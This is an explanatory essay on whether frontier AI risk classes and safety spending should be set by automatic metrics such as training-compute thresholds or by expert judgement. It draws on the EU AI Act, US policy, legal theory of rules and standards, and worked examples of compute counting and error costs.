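# Automatic metrics or expert judgement: how AI developers' risk classes and safety spending should be set

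## The decision and the two ways of making it

Governments and AI companies sort AI models, and sometimes the companies behind them, into risk classes. A risk class is a category that a law, a supervisor or a company assigns to a model or developer, and it determines which safety duties apply. (A supervisor is a public authority that oversees and can examine a regulated company.) A developer may have to do little more than paperwork for a model in a low class, but for one in a high class it may have to run extensive tests, guard the model against theft and delay the release until the test results are in.

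There are two basic ways to assign the class. One is to measure something, such as the computing power used to train the model, and set the class by that number alone. The other is to have someone look at the case and decide.

### What follows from a risk class

The European Union's AI Act has two classes for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and power chatbots and coding assistants. Every developer of such a model must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The higher class is for models "with systemic risk", which is roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models.

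CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists four further duties for developers in the higher class (CSET, 2025). They must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models from hackers and physical intruders. A voluntary Code of Practice turns these duties into procedures. A developer that signs the code must always examine four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. In some cases it must also bring in independent evaluators, which is the nearest thing in the scheme to an audit. It may release a model only when it has found every systemic risk acceptable.

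In the United States, the class has much smaller consequences. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), creates a class of "covered frontier models" with advanced cyber capabilities. Developers of these models can give the government access for up to 30 days before trusted partners get it. The arrangement is voluntary, and the order rules out interpreting it as a licensing requirement.

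The more serious the consequences of a risk class, the more accurate the classification has to be. A crude method may be enough if the only consequence is closer scrutiny, but it is harder to defend if the consequence is a blocked release. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) make a similar distinction in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They accept training compute as a first filter for scrutiny and precautionary security, but not as the test of whether a risky activity may go ahead.

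### Who assigns it

Legislators assign risk classes in advance by writing the criteria into law, while supervisors assign them case by case. When a supervisor places a named model or company in a class, lawyers call this a designation. Developers have a larger part in assigning classes than one might expect.

Even where the law sets the criterion, the developer usually has the facts needed to apply it. The AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition for the higher class, or after the developer learns that it will. The Commission can step in if it discovers an unreported model (*Art. 52 AI Act*, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter from civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers, who object that the most demanding obligations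 depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including the figures for computing power.

Developers also set their own risk classes. Koessler and colleagues report that by 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a policy with capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a defined ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, at which stronger safeguards are due. The EU code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute publishes online, likewise has each developer define its own "systemic risk tiers" and describe the safeguards it would need at each tier. Under Commitment 4, the developer also decides whether to continue with development or release. According to CSET, the main restraint is that the developer must choose how much risk it will accept before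 it knows how the model scores.

### Three questions that people run together

Someone who says "compute thresholds are a bad idea" could mean that models are the wrong thing to classify, that training compute is poor evidence of risk, or that no number should determine the risk class without a person reviewing it. Answering one of these objections does not answer the others.

A risk class can attach to a model, a company or a use. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue for the company. They reason that an AI system's risk now comes not just from the model but also from the scaffolding (software built around the model so that it can act) and the computing power the system uses while it runs. Large developers also do dangerous things that are not properties of any model, such as handling secret algorithms. The EU has a separate set of "high-risk"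 classes for uses, including recruitment, creditworthiness checks and the pricing of life and health insurance. The duties for these classes apply from 2 December 2027, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The same model can therefore be part of a high-risk system when an employer uses it to screen applicants, but not when a tourist uses it to plan a holiday.

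Koessler and colleagues compare three kinds of evidence, which differ in how close they come to the harm itself. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). It is easy to measure and a developer can forecast it early, but it is a distant proxy for risk. A model's capabilities are a closer proxy but take more work to evaluate. An estimate of the risk itself, as a likelihood and a severity of harm, would be the ideal evidence if anyone could produce it reliably. Aviation regulators use such estimates. In the United States, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should stay below one in a billion per flight hour. Koessler and colleagues judge that risk estimates for AI are still highly unreliable.

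The final decision can follow from a rule that requires no discretion, or it can rest with an official, a panel of outsiders or the developer's own staff.

The answers can be combined fairly freely. For example, Ball and Ramakrishnan reject using training compute and reject classifying models, but one trigger they suggest, a certain amount of annual spending on AI research and development, is just as mechanical as a compute threshold.

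| Scheme | What gets the class | Evidence | Final call |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU systemic risk, by presumption | Model | Training compute | The number, unless the developer successfully contests it |
| EU systemic risk, by designation | Model | Criteria in an annex to the AI Act | European Commission |
| EU high-risk systems | Use | Field in which the system works | List in the law |
| US covered frontier models | Model | Classified tests of cyber capability | Director of the National Security Agency |
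| Tiers under the EU code | Model | Capability tests and risk estimates | Developer |
| Proposal of Ball and Ramakrishnan | Company | For example, yearly spending on AI research | The number |

### Automatic metric and expert judgement

Automatic metrics and expert judgement differ in how the final decision about a risk class is made. An automatic metric is a measured quantity that determines the class without a decision by an official. If *x* is the measured quantity and *t* is the threshold, the class is high when *x* > *t* and low otherwise, so two people who agree on *x* and *t* must also agree on the class.

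Expert judgement means that officials, outside experts or company staff weigh the evidence in a case and decide the risk class. Two competent people can read the same file and choose different classes without either making an arithmetic error.

Almost no real scheme relies purely on automatic metrics or purely on expert judgement. Even with a metric, people have to choose the quantity and the threshold and decide how to count. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no finding in the machine-learning literature showed that models above that threshold were particularly likely to cause a catastrophe. Supporters of the bill wanted to capture the generation of models after GPT-4, and 10^26 was their estimate of where that generation would begin. Counting also takes judgement. If a training run crashes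 and the developer restarts it from an earlier point, someone has to decide whether the repeated work counts twice. People must also revisit the threshold from time to time. The EU's classification rule, which the European Commission publishes as *Article 51*, obliges the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art.

At the other end, experts spend much of their time reading numbers. The US order calls for a benchmark and a threshold as well as a determination by the Director of the National Security Agency, and its text does not settle how far the Director may depart from the score. If the Director may never depart from it, the scheme is close to an automatic metric with a formal sign-off. Koessler and colleagues distinguish between a threshold that *determines* a decision, as the sole basis of a strict rule, and one that *informs* it, as one consideration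 among several. Numbers can also hide judgement, because the likelihood in a risk estimate can come from an expert's opinion as well as from historical data or a model. There is little historical data for a harm that has never happened.

A rebuttable presumption is a middle option, in which a metric assigns a class by default and the company can contest it with evidence. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP works this way.

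The two methods differ largely in when people exercise their judgement. People who set an automatic metric judge once, beforehand, for every model until someone revises the rule, while experts judge each model afresh, when they can examine it.

### Misses and false alarms

Either method can put a dangerous model in a low class (a miss) or a harmless model in a high class (a false alarm).

If a risky model is missed, the stricter duties to test it, secure it and report its accidents do not apply. A false alarm costs the developer money and takes up the supervisor's attention. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that rules covering too much would draw regulators away from the risks that most need scrutiny, when governments have few people with the technical skill to do the work. Which error is worse depends on how much harm the missed model could do and how heavy the duties are.

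There are signs of both in practice, though they are weaker than they first look. The European Commission, in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), accepts that some models below the threshold may also pose systemic risks, for instance because very many people use them or because of their scaffolding. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024. It could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and it almost certainly fell below the Californian threshold. But o1-mini counts as a miss only if it was dangerous, and Ball and Ramakrishnan claim at most that such models "may well have somewhat dangerous capabilities".

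On the other side, the independent experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 developers would fall under it. They cite estimates that hundreds of models will be above the EU's threshold within a few years. Many of those models may be harmless, but the number above the threshold doesn't show how many.

Discussions of real cases tend to stall because people disagree about how dangerous the model was. Two invented models avoid this problem because their dangers are specified in advance.

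- **Model A.** Its developer used 3×10^25 FLOP to train it. It is mediocre at everything dangerous: it gives no real help with weapons, and it is a poor hacker.
- **Model B.** Its developer used 6×10^24 FLOP, a fifth as much. It is excellent at finding software vulnerabilities, the flaws through which an attacker can break into a computer system.

A threshold of 10^25 FLOP misclassifies both models. Model A is at three times the threshold, so it falls in the high-risk class, which is a false alarm. Model B is at 60 percent of the threshold, so it falls in the low-risk class, which is a miss.

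No value of the threshold *t* classifies both models correctly, because training compute ranks them in the wrong order. A threshold low enough to catch Model B (below 6×10^24) also catches Model A, and one high enough to let Model A go (at least 3×10^25) also misses Model B.

A good test of hacking skill would rank the two models correctly, but it would miss the danger from a third model that was skilled at working with pathogens. A capable expert could also rank the two correctly if they had a reason to examine Model B. The pair was deliberately chosen as a hard case, so it shows that a compute threshold can fail in both directions at once, but not how often that happens.

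### The same question about money

Even after a model is put in the right risk class, somebody has to decide how much safety investment is enough. Safety investment is the money, staff, computing power and time that a developer uses to reduce the risks of its models. A requirement to "evaluate the model", for example, could mean an afternoon with a standard test or a year's work for a large team.

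The EU's code leaves safety spending to judgement. Its Measure 8.2 requires "appropriate" resources for the people responsible for managing risk, as the European Commission explains in *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). These resources include staff, money, access to information and computing power, but the measure doesn't specify how much of each. A law could instead use a formula, as bank capital rules do to set how much capital a bank must hold against losses. But a formula has the weaknesses of the metric it relies on. If a law set safety investment at a fixed share of training cost, and each operation cost the same, the developer of Model A would have to spend five times as much as the developer of Model B, even though Model B is the one that needs the safety work.

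## Predictability against accuracy

Legal scholars have long argued about how precise a law should be, and much of their work applies to risk classes. They distinguish rules from standards. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, because lawmakers decided in advance how fast is too fast. An instruction to "drive safely" is a standard, because a police officer or a judge decides afterwards whether somebody's driving was safe. In these terms, an automatic metric is a rule, while experts who judge a model apply a standard.

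A developer can usually predict how a rule will classify its model, but officials applying a standard are more likely to classify the model correctly. Most of the debate is about how much predictability or accuracy to give up for the other.

### Why every rule misfires

Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, describes a rule as a generalisation with a purpose behind it. Lawmakers who set the minimum driving age at sixteen want to keep irresponsible drivers off the road, but age is only a rough guide to responsibility. The rule covers too much because it bars some fifteen-year-olds who would drive well, and too little because it allows some thirty-year-olds who drive terribly. In a risk class, these errors are false alarms and misses. Better drafting helps only up to a point, because a rule that fits its purpose perfectly today may fit badly in a future case that its drafters could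 not have imagined.

An official could avoid these errors by ignoring the rule whenever it gave a bad result, but Schauer argues that it would then be only a rule of thumb. A real rule gives people a reason to follow it even when the result is bad. In *United States v. Locke*, one of his examples, a statute set a filing deadline of "before December 31", an obvious drafting mistake. The claimants filed on December 31, and the Supreme Court held them to the literal wording. Likewise, a compute threshold is an automatic metric only if a model above it stays in the high class even when everyone can see that the model is harmless.

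Diver, in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), shows how hard it is to write a rule that is both predictable and accurate. He compares the American rule that stopped airline pilots from flying commercially at sixty with two alternatives. One bars any pilot who poses an "unreasonable risk" of an accident. The other uses long tables that combine age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements. Everyone understands the age limit, but it grounds many good pilots and may leave some dangerous ones flying. The "unreasonable risk" rule matches the purpose, but two examiners may read it very differently. The tables are objective and may separate safe pilots from dangerous ones quite well, but they are laborious to use.

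Diver assesses rules by their transparency (people agree on what the words mean), accessibility (people can apply them without much effort) and congruence (the results match the purpose). Predictability depends mostly on transparency, while accuracy is much the same as congruence. Diver suggests measuring these qualities by asking a sample of the people a rule affects to apply it to hypothetical cases. Agreement among the respondents would measure transparency, agreement with the rulemaker's intended answers would measure congruence, and the time or money respondents spent would measure accessibility. A supervisor could run this test on AI developers before adopting a new criterion.

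### When a rule is worth writing

Ehrlich and Posner (1974), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, argued that lawmakers should make laws more precise only as long as the benefit exceeds the cost. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared the cost of settling what the law requires before anyone acts, as a rule does, with the cost of settling it afterwards, as a standard does.

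Rules usually take more work to write, because lawmakers have to research the possible cases in advance. Standards usually take more work to apply, both for the officials who decide cases and for the people who have to predict those decisions. Lawmakers do the work of writing once, but the work of applying recurs with every case, so rules save effort overall when many similar cases arise.

Suppose a rule costs *W* more to write than a standard, the standard costs *s* more to apply in each case, and *n* cases come up before the rule needs rewriting. If both give equally good results, the rule is cheaper when *n* × *s* > *W*. For example, if *W* is fifty times *s*, the rule is cheaper when more than fifty cases come up.

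Frontier AI looks like a poor candidate for a rule on this test. There are few cases, since perhaps a dozen developers fall under the safety chapter of the EU code, whereas a speed limit applies to millions of drivers. The cases also differ, because a model that is good at hacking and a model that is good at biology are dangerous for different reasons. And they change quickly, so a rule may need rewriting before it has been used enough to justify the work of writing it.

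Diver reaches a similar view by a different argument. He expects precise rules where an agency has a heavy caseload. Among four American agencies he studied, the Mine Safety and Health Administration had the largest caseload and the most transparent standard for penalties. But he expects lawmakers to put accuracy first when licensing large and complicated activities, because the decisions are rarer, the stakes of each are high, and officials have to predict future conduct. Classifying a frontier model is closer to these decisions, such as licensing a bank, than to routine ones, such as licensing a driver.

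Every developer has to find out whether the strict duties apply to it, including the many whose models are nowhere near dangerous and will never be examined by a supervisor. A small company can quickly check its training compute against a threshold, but it might need a lawyer and a set of tests to find out whether its model has "dangerous capabilities". A rule that is easy to check can therefore be worth having for the many small models, even if it sorts the largest ones badly. Estimates that hundreds of models will soon pass the EU's threshold also weaken the case for judgement, because experts would have many more models to review.

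### The argument for automatic metrics

People who want a number to settle the risk class usually rely on some version of these premises:

1. Developers must plan before they train a model, so they need to know its class in advance.
2. Equal treatment needs a fixed line.
3. A fixed line limits political pressure.

Planning is the most practical of these concerns, because the stricter duties affect hiring, security and the release date. A developer can forecast its training compute early, but it can't test a model before the model exists. Knowing the class settles only part of the plan, though, since a developer in the EU's higher class that follows the code must still find every systemic risk acceptable before release, and it can't know in advance how that will turn out. Predictability also helps mainly developers near the threshold. A company planning one of the world's largest training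 runs can expect to land in the high class under either method, and a company with a tiny model can expect the low one. Schauer, who is quite sympathetic to rules, leaves predictability out of his main argument because he thinks people often overstate it.

Equal treatment is a stronger argument for automatic metrics. As Diver points out, a transparent rule defines which cases are alike and separates the result from the person who decides, so two developers with the same number get the same class whoever is in office. But the metric may group cases by the wrong feature. Diver gives the example of a ban on pilots whose surnames end in a vowel, which is consistent but indefensible. Training compute is a much better criterion than surnames. Still, two models with the same compute and very different dangers are treated equally only in the sense that they fall on the same side of the threshold.

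Schauer sees rules mainly as a way to allocate power. A police officer enforcing a speed limit decides how fast a car was going, but not what the limit should be. Likewise, a supervisor bound by a threshold cannot give in to political pressure to spare a well-connected company or single out an unpopular one.

Lobbyists can still put pressure on whoever sets the threshold. Diver expects arbitrary rules to attract constant demands for change, and thinks their defenders may end up granting exceptions. Even so, a fight over a threshold affects every developer near it and is harder to keep quiet than a request for one favourable decision. The more serious problem is that a supervisor without discretion also can't act on a dangerous model below the threshold. Taking power away from officials makes most sense when the people who wrote the rule knew at least as much as the officials do, but those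 who draft rules for frontier AI have to write about models that nobody has built.

### The argument for expert judgement

The case for judgement also has three premises:

1. The risk of a model has many causes.
2. No formula covers them all.
3. An expert can see the exception.

Few people dispute that risk depends on scaffolding, the number of users and the developer's safeguards as well as the model's abilities. But having many causes doesn't by itself justify expert judgement, because a lawmaker could measure more things. Kaplow separates how complicated a law should be from whether people fill in its content before or after the event. The tables for pilots, for example, are complicated but still a rule.

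The case for a formula depends largely on whether anyone could write one. Doctors who draw up a table for assessing pilots can use long records of heart rates and eyesight. Nobody has comparable records of catastrophes caused by AI, so it is very hard to say how much weight each cause should get. Experts lack those records too, so a committee may know no better than the author of a formula how much an extra million users adds to the risk. Evidence from banking also suggests that simple measures can sometimes work better than complex ones.

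Metric sceptics consider the third premise the most important, with good reason: a person can respond to a danger that the drafters never thought of, and a formula can't. An expert could move Model B from the earlier example to the high class as soon as its hacking skill became known. But somebody has to reveal that skill, and developers have a strong incentive to point out exceptions that would lower their class and keep quiet about those that would raise it.

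Legal habits may also lead officials to correct false alarms more readily than misses, although a miss may do far more harm. Schauer observes that admitting a guide dog to a restaurant with a "no dogs" rule seems to take less authority than extending the rule to keep out bears and pigs. The AI equivalents are removing a harmless model from the high-risk class and adding a dangerous model that the rule's wording doesn't cover.

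Experts also make mistakes, and studies have measured how much they disagree with one another. Diver describes the trade-off as one in which making a rule more precise replaces errors in applying it with errors in drafting it. Calculation can partly settle which errors are worse.

### What the errors cost

In an example with invented numbers, 10 of 100 models are dangerous. The metric misses 3 of the dangerous models and raises 15 false alarms. The experts miss only 2 and raise only 10 false alarms, but they have to review all 100 models, and each review imposes a burden *D* of delay and uncertainty.

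Suppose a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 20. The metric's 3 misses and 15 false alarms then cost 3 × 20 + 15 = 75. The experts' 2 misses and 10 false alarms cost 2 × 20 + 10 = 50, and their 100 reviews add *D* each. Judgement is cheaper when 50 + 100*D* < 75, so a review must cost less than a quarter of what a false alarm costs. If a false alarm cost a developer $4 million in needless duties, the limit would be $1 million per review.

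People disagree most about the cost of a miss, *M*. Judgement is the better choice when *D* is below (*M* + 5) / 100.

| Cost of a miss | Cost of the metric's errors | Cost of the experts' errors | Judgement wins if *D* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 12 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 30 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 75 | 50 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 315 | 210 | 1.05 |
| 1,000 | 3,015 | 2,010 | 10.05 |

If a miss is no worse than a false alarm, expert judgement beats automatic metrics only when reviews are almost free. If a miss is a hundred times worse, judgement wins even when each review costs slightly more than a false alarm. Someone who thinks a missed model could cause a catastrophe should therefore accept slow and expensive reviews, as long as experts miss fewer models than the metrics do.

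Suppose the experts miss 4 dangerous models instead of 2 and everything else stays the same. If each miss costs 20, their errors cost 90 against the metric's 75, so the metric is the better choice even if the reviews are free. If each miss costs 100, the totals are 410 and 315. A high cost of misses therefore favours whichever method misses fewer models, and in the original example the experts missed only one fewer than the metric. A supervisor with only a few years of experience could hardly tell whether its experts would miss two or four out of ten.

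The calculation can also include the number of cases. Suppose that writing and updating the metric costs 10. That is 0.1 per model for 100 models, and if a miss costs 20, the limit on *D* rises from 0.25 to 0.35. With only 20 models in the same proportions, it is 0.5 per model, and the limit rises to 0.75. Judgement therefore compares better when there are few cases, as Kaplow's theory predicts. This advantage shrinks if the supervisor has to employ a team of experts however few models there are to review, because each review then costs more when there are fewer reviews.

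### Making judgement easier to predict

Since *D* includes uncertainty as well as delay, a supervisor can reduce it by making its decisions easier to predict. It can start by publishing its criteria. Courts have sometimes required this. Diver describes a state judge who barred a liquor licensing board from refusing further applications until it had written rules explaining what it meant by the "public interest".

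However, a list of criteria may be less informative to developers than it seems. Diver considers telling examiners who apply the "unreasonable risk" standard to pilots to take account of age, physical condition, alertness, skill and experience. He thinks this would help very little, because nobody would know how much each factor counted. The European Commission's power to designate models also rests on a list of criteria in an annex, so developers need some idea of how the criteria are weighted to predict a designation.

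A supervisor can make its judgements more predictable by publishing its reasons. If it explains that it put a model in the high class mainly because of its hacking skill, and that the number of users made no difference, the next developer learns something about how the supervisor weighs those factors. If the supervisor also treats its earlier decisions as precedents, the standard gradually becomes something like a rule. Schauer describes a decision-maker who seeks the best result in each case but considers the value of having a rule when deciding. A supervisor of this type would break with a precedent only when the reasons for doing so outweighed the disruption to developers who had relied on it.

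Precedents accumulate slowly when there are few cases, and a decision about last year's models may be a poor guide to a new kind of system. Appeals help in a different way, by giving developers a chance to correct mistakes and forcing the supervisor to defend its reasoning. But they have to be quick, because a developer gains little from winning an appeal after it has replaced the model.

How precise the criteria need to be also depends on the size of the supervisor's staff. Diver argues that agencies need less precise instructions for their own staff than for the public, because the staff share training and work under close supervision. A small office that reviews every frontier model could apply fairly vague criteria consistently, whereas dozens of local offices would need something closer to a formula.

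### When a precise rule is hard to predict

A developer can rely on a threshold only while it stays the same. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance each year that lawmakers change the threshold, and a developer plans its models two years ahead. The chance of at least one change before release is 1 − 0.7², or 51 percent. A planned model that needs 2×10^25 FLOP is above the EU's present threshold of 10^25, but raising the threshold to 3×10^25 would put it in the lower risk class. The developer therefore doesn't know which class to plan for, even though the rule is precise on any given day.

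A fixed threshold also matches the danger less and less well as the technology changes. Diver notes that amending a rule is costly and that the old errors continue in the meantime. When progress is rapid, lawmakers must therefore either update an automatic metric often, which makes it less predictable, or let it become less accurate. They can reduce the problem by announcing changes well in advance and applying them only to models whose training starts later.

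A rule can also be hard to predict because it is unclear how its parts fit together. In *Rebuilding the pyramid* (2025), Gil Gasiola finds this problem in the EU's classes for AI systems, which mostly depend on how people use a system rather than on training compute. The European Commission explains these classes with a pyramid of four levels: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. He points out that the AI Act explicitly defines only the high-risk level, and he argues that the pyramid misdescribes the rest.

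The "limited risk" level, for example, consists of transparency duties that apply alongside the other levels, so he doesn't count it as a separate class. The pyramid also leaves out a class that he thinks the law does contain, for systems in critical fields that pose no significant risk. He warns that these problems, along with exceptions to the list of banned practices, could lead to conflicting interpretations and even loopholes. A company that picks the wrong class may leave risks unaddressed and face a fine, or it may comply with stricter rules than it needs to. His evidence is a close reading of the law, so it shows where companies could misclassify their systems but not how many do.

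Gil Gasiola proposes a decision diagram, a series of yes-or-no questions that leads to exactly one class for each system. The diagram would fix the order of the questions, but companies and officials would still have to answer them, and two competent lawyers could disagree about whether a particular recruitment tool poses a significant risk.

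## Training compute as a measure of risk

Lawmakers who want an automatic metric for advanced AI models have mostly chosen training compute. The EU put its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and a 2023 American executive order set reporting duties at 10^26. Such a threshold works only if people can count the operations reliably and the count is related to danger. The EU has largely settled how to count, but it is much less certain that the count still tracks danger.

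### Counting the operations

A language model contains a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training gradually adjusts. Developers cut the training text into tokens (words or parts of words). For each token the computer makes a forward pass, in which the model predicts what comes next, and a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change to improve the prediction. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass takes about four. With *P* parameters and *D* training tokens, training compute *C* is therefore roughly

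*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

This formula suits a dense model, in which every parameter helps process every token. For instance, training a dense model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (2×10^11) × (1.5×10^13) = 1.8×10^25 FLOP, which is 80 percent above the EU's threshold.

Many large models are instead mixtures of experts, which divide their parameters into groups and use only a few groups for each token. For these models, *P* should be the number of active parameters, those that process a given token. Suppose a model has 1 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active. Training it on the same 15 trillion tokens takes 4.5×10^24 FLOP, less than half the threshold. Using the total number of parameters by mistake would give 9×10^25 FLOP, twenty times the correct figure.

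The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also let developers calculate training compute, *C*, from hardware use. If *N* chips run for *L* seconds, each with a peak speed of *H* operations per second, and average a share *U* of that peak, then *C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*. In one of the Commission's examples, a model trained for 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50 percent utilisation, used about 6.5×10^23 FLOP. On the same assumptions, the model with 200 billion parameters would need about 10 million chip-hours, or six weeks on 10,000 chips.

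Developers can use any method to estimate training compute, provided that in their best judgement the result is accurate to within 30 percent of the figure they report. If a developer reports 8×10^24 FLOP, the true figure could be as high as 1.04×10^25, and if it reports 1.4×10^25, the true figure could be as low as 9.8×10^24. For models in this range, the risk class depends partly on the developer's assumptions, which it has to document.

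### What belongs in the count

Training has several stages. Pre-training on a huge amount of text takes a long time and gives a model its general abilities. Developers then fine-tune the model on smaller, selected datasets and use reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. Some of the training text may be synthetic data, generated by another model. Developers can also merge several models, for example by averaging their parameters.

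In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) propose counting only pre-training compute. Researchers have mostly studied how performance depends on pre-training compute, so a threshold that includes later stages has less evidence to support it. The later stages also seemed to them too small to matter, because fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, and about 14 percent in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. Recounting compute for every fine-tuned version would also be a lot of work for very little information.

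But Heim and Koessler also report that improvements made after pre-training can add as much capability as 5 to 20 times more training compute. Counting the extra operations doesn't solve this problem. If fine-tuning takes 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, the count for the 200-billion-parameter model rises only from 1.8×10^25 to 1.82×10^25, while its abilities may improve greatly. Their fine-tuning figures also predate OpenAI's release of o1 in September 2024, and developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning.

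Under the AI Act, training compute includes all computation meant to improve the model before release, so the European Commission's general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

| Work | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes, because they update the model's parameters |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Yes, including samples that the developer throws away |
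| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training models that the developer merges into the new one | Yes |
| Training a larger model that the new one learns to imitate | No |
| Training a separate model that scores answers | No |
| Failed experiments and exploratory research | No |
| Safety tests | No |

Under these rules, if a developer merges two models trained with 6×10^24 FLOP each, the merged model counts as 1.2×10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold even though neither original was. If a developer generates 100 synthetic samples and keeps the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. The Commission doesn't mention training runs that crash and restart, but its general rule suggests that the lost compute need not count, since it contributed nothing to the finished model.

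Compute used after release also counts, because the Commission treats everything the developer does after the start of the main pre-training run as work on the same model. A model released at 9×10^24 FLOP would therefore move into the higher class if its developer later used another 1.5×10^24 FLOP for reinforcement learning.

A different rule applies when another company fine-tunes the model. That company takes on a developer's duties if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, which would be 6×10^24 FLOP for the 200-billion-parameter model. If the model is in the higher class and the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the limit is instead a third of the threshold for that class, about 3.3×10^24 FLOP. The Commission expects few companies to reach these amounts at present.

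These guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, so a developer that counts compute differently risks enforcement action.

### From operations to danger

Heim and Koessler connect training compute to risk through a chain of correlations. More compute tends to reduce a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to pose greater risk.

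The link between compute and loss has the most evidence behind it. Researchers have found patterns, called scaling laws, that let developers predict roughly how far the loss will fall when they use more compute. These patterns come from past data, though, and might not hold for models built in a new way.

Capabilities improve less smoothly than loss. On some tasks, larger models did worse than smaller ones, although on some of those tasks even larger models did better again. Other abilities seem to appear suddenly, sometimes only because the test gives no credit for an almost correct answer. A supervisor therefore can't assume that a model slightly above a compute threshold is only slightly more capable than one slightly below it.

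The link between capabilities and risk is the hardest to measure. A more capable model can do more harm if misused, and more people will probably rely on it, which makes its failures more serious. But it may also fail less often. Heim and Koessler think nobody can yet tell which of these two effects on failures is larger. Risk also depends on factors that training compute doesn't measure, such as how many people want to misuse the model, whether it helps attackers more than defenders, and how well society copes with attacks and accidents.

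Compute can be a weak measure of risk even if each of the three links between them is fairly strong. Suppose that each link has a correlation of 0.8, which would be high, and that each step depends only on the one before it. The correlation between compute and risk is then 0.8³, or about 0.51, so compute accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in risk. The 0.8 is invented, but the real chain has the same problem.

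Other arguments for compute are about convenience. Developers can forecast their compute, so the Commission expects an estimate before the main pre-training run, and the two-week notification deadline can start before training does. Outsiders can also check the figure to some extent, because a company that rents out computing power can see how much a customer used without learning how the customer's model works. This check is less helpful when the developer owns its data centres, because there is no independent provider to ask.

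Cost also rises with compute, so a high threshold spares small developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that in 2024 the computing power for a training run cost about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million at 10^26. They assume a low rental price and leave out the cost of staff and experiments. Few universities or start-ups could afford that, and those that could were better able to pay for safety tests.

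This protection weakens as chips improve. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the number of operations a dollar buys on machine learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. If that continued, the $7 million run would cost about $260,000 in 2034. By then, a fixed threshold would cover many small companies and perhaps some university departments.

### Compute as a first filter

Because compute is a crude measure of risk, Heim and Koessler want it to trigger only cheap duties that a supervisor can reverse, while expensive or irreversible ones should depend on better evidence. A developer whose model exceeded the threshold would notify the supervisor and test the model, and the results would determine which safeguards it needed. The developer might have to take a few precautions in the meantime, such as protecting the model from theft, but could drop them if they proved unnecessary.

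Other regulators use filters like this. The US Environmental Protection Agency starts some ecological assessments by checking whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set value, and studies the site thoroughly only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to assess their systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the EU.

The best-known criticism comes from Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the language-model developer Cohere. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer that draws on one of her essays, disputes both main steps of the argument. Developers can make a model more capable without using more training compute, by choosing better data, improving its design or letting it use tools. A capable model may be more or less dangerous depending on its training data, its safeguards and the setting in which people use it.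 Cohere warns that a compute threshold could encourage developers to manipulate the measure, subject the wrong models to scrutiny and draw safety staff away from present harms. As a developer, Cohere has an interest in how governments set the threshold, but its technical points don't depend on that interest.

Its evidence includes small models that outperformed much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, did better than Falcon 180B, with 180 billion, and Cohere's own Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM 176B. However, these comparisons are about size, and a smaller model can take more compute to train. In the Commission's examples, a model with 600 million parameters took 1.3×10^23 FLOP to train, while one with 3.8 billion took only 7.5×10^22, because the smaller model was trained on eleven times as many tokens. Llama-3 8B would have needed 22.5 times as many tokens as Falcon 180B to use as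 much compute. It very likely used less, but the comparison doesn't show how much less.

The small models in these pairs were also newer, so their developers had better methods. The examples are therefore strong evidence that a fixed threshold goes out of date, but weaker evidence against using compute to compare models of the same generation, which is what Heim and Koessler mostly defend. With the same design and training method, less compute generally produces a less capable model. Compute may therefore rank this year's models reasonably well and still be a poor way to compare them with models from three years ago.

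Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the purpose of the thresholds and misdescribes the laws that use them. They agree with her that compute is a very crude proxy for risk, but disagree about whether it is good enough for a filter.

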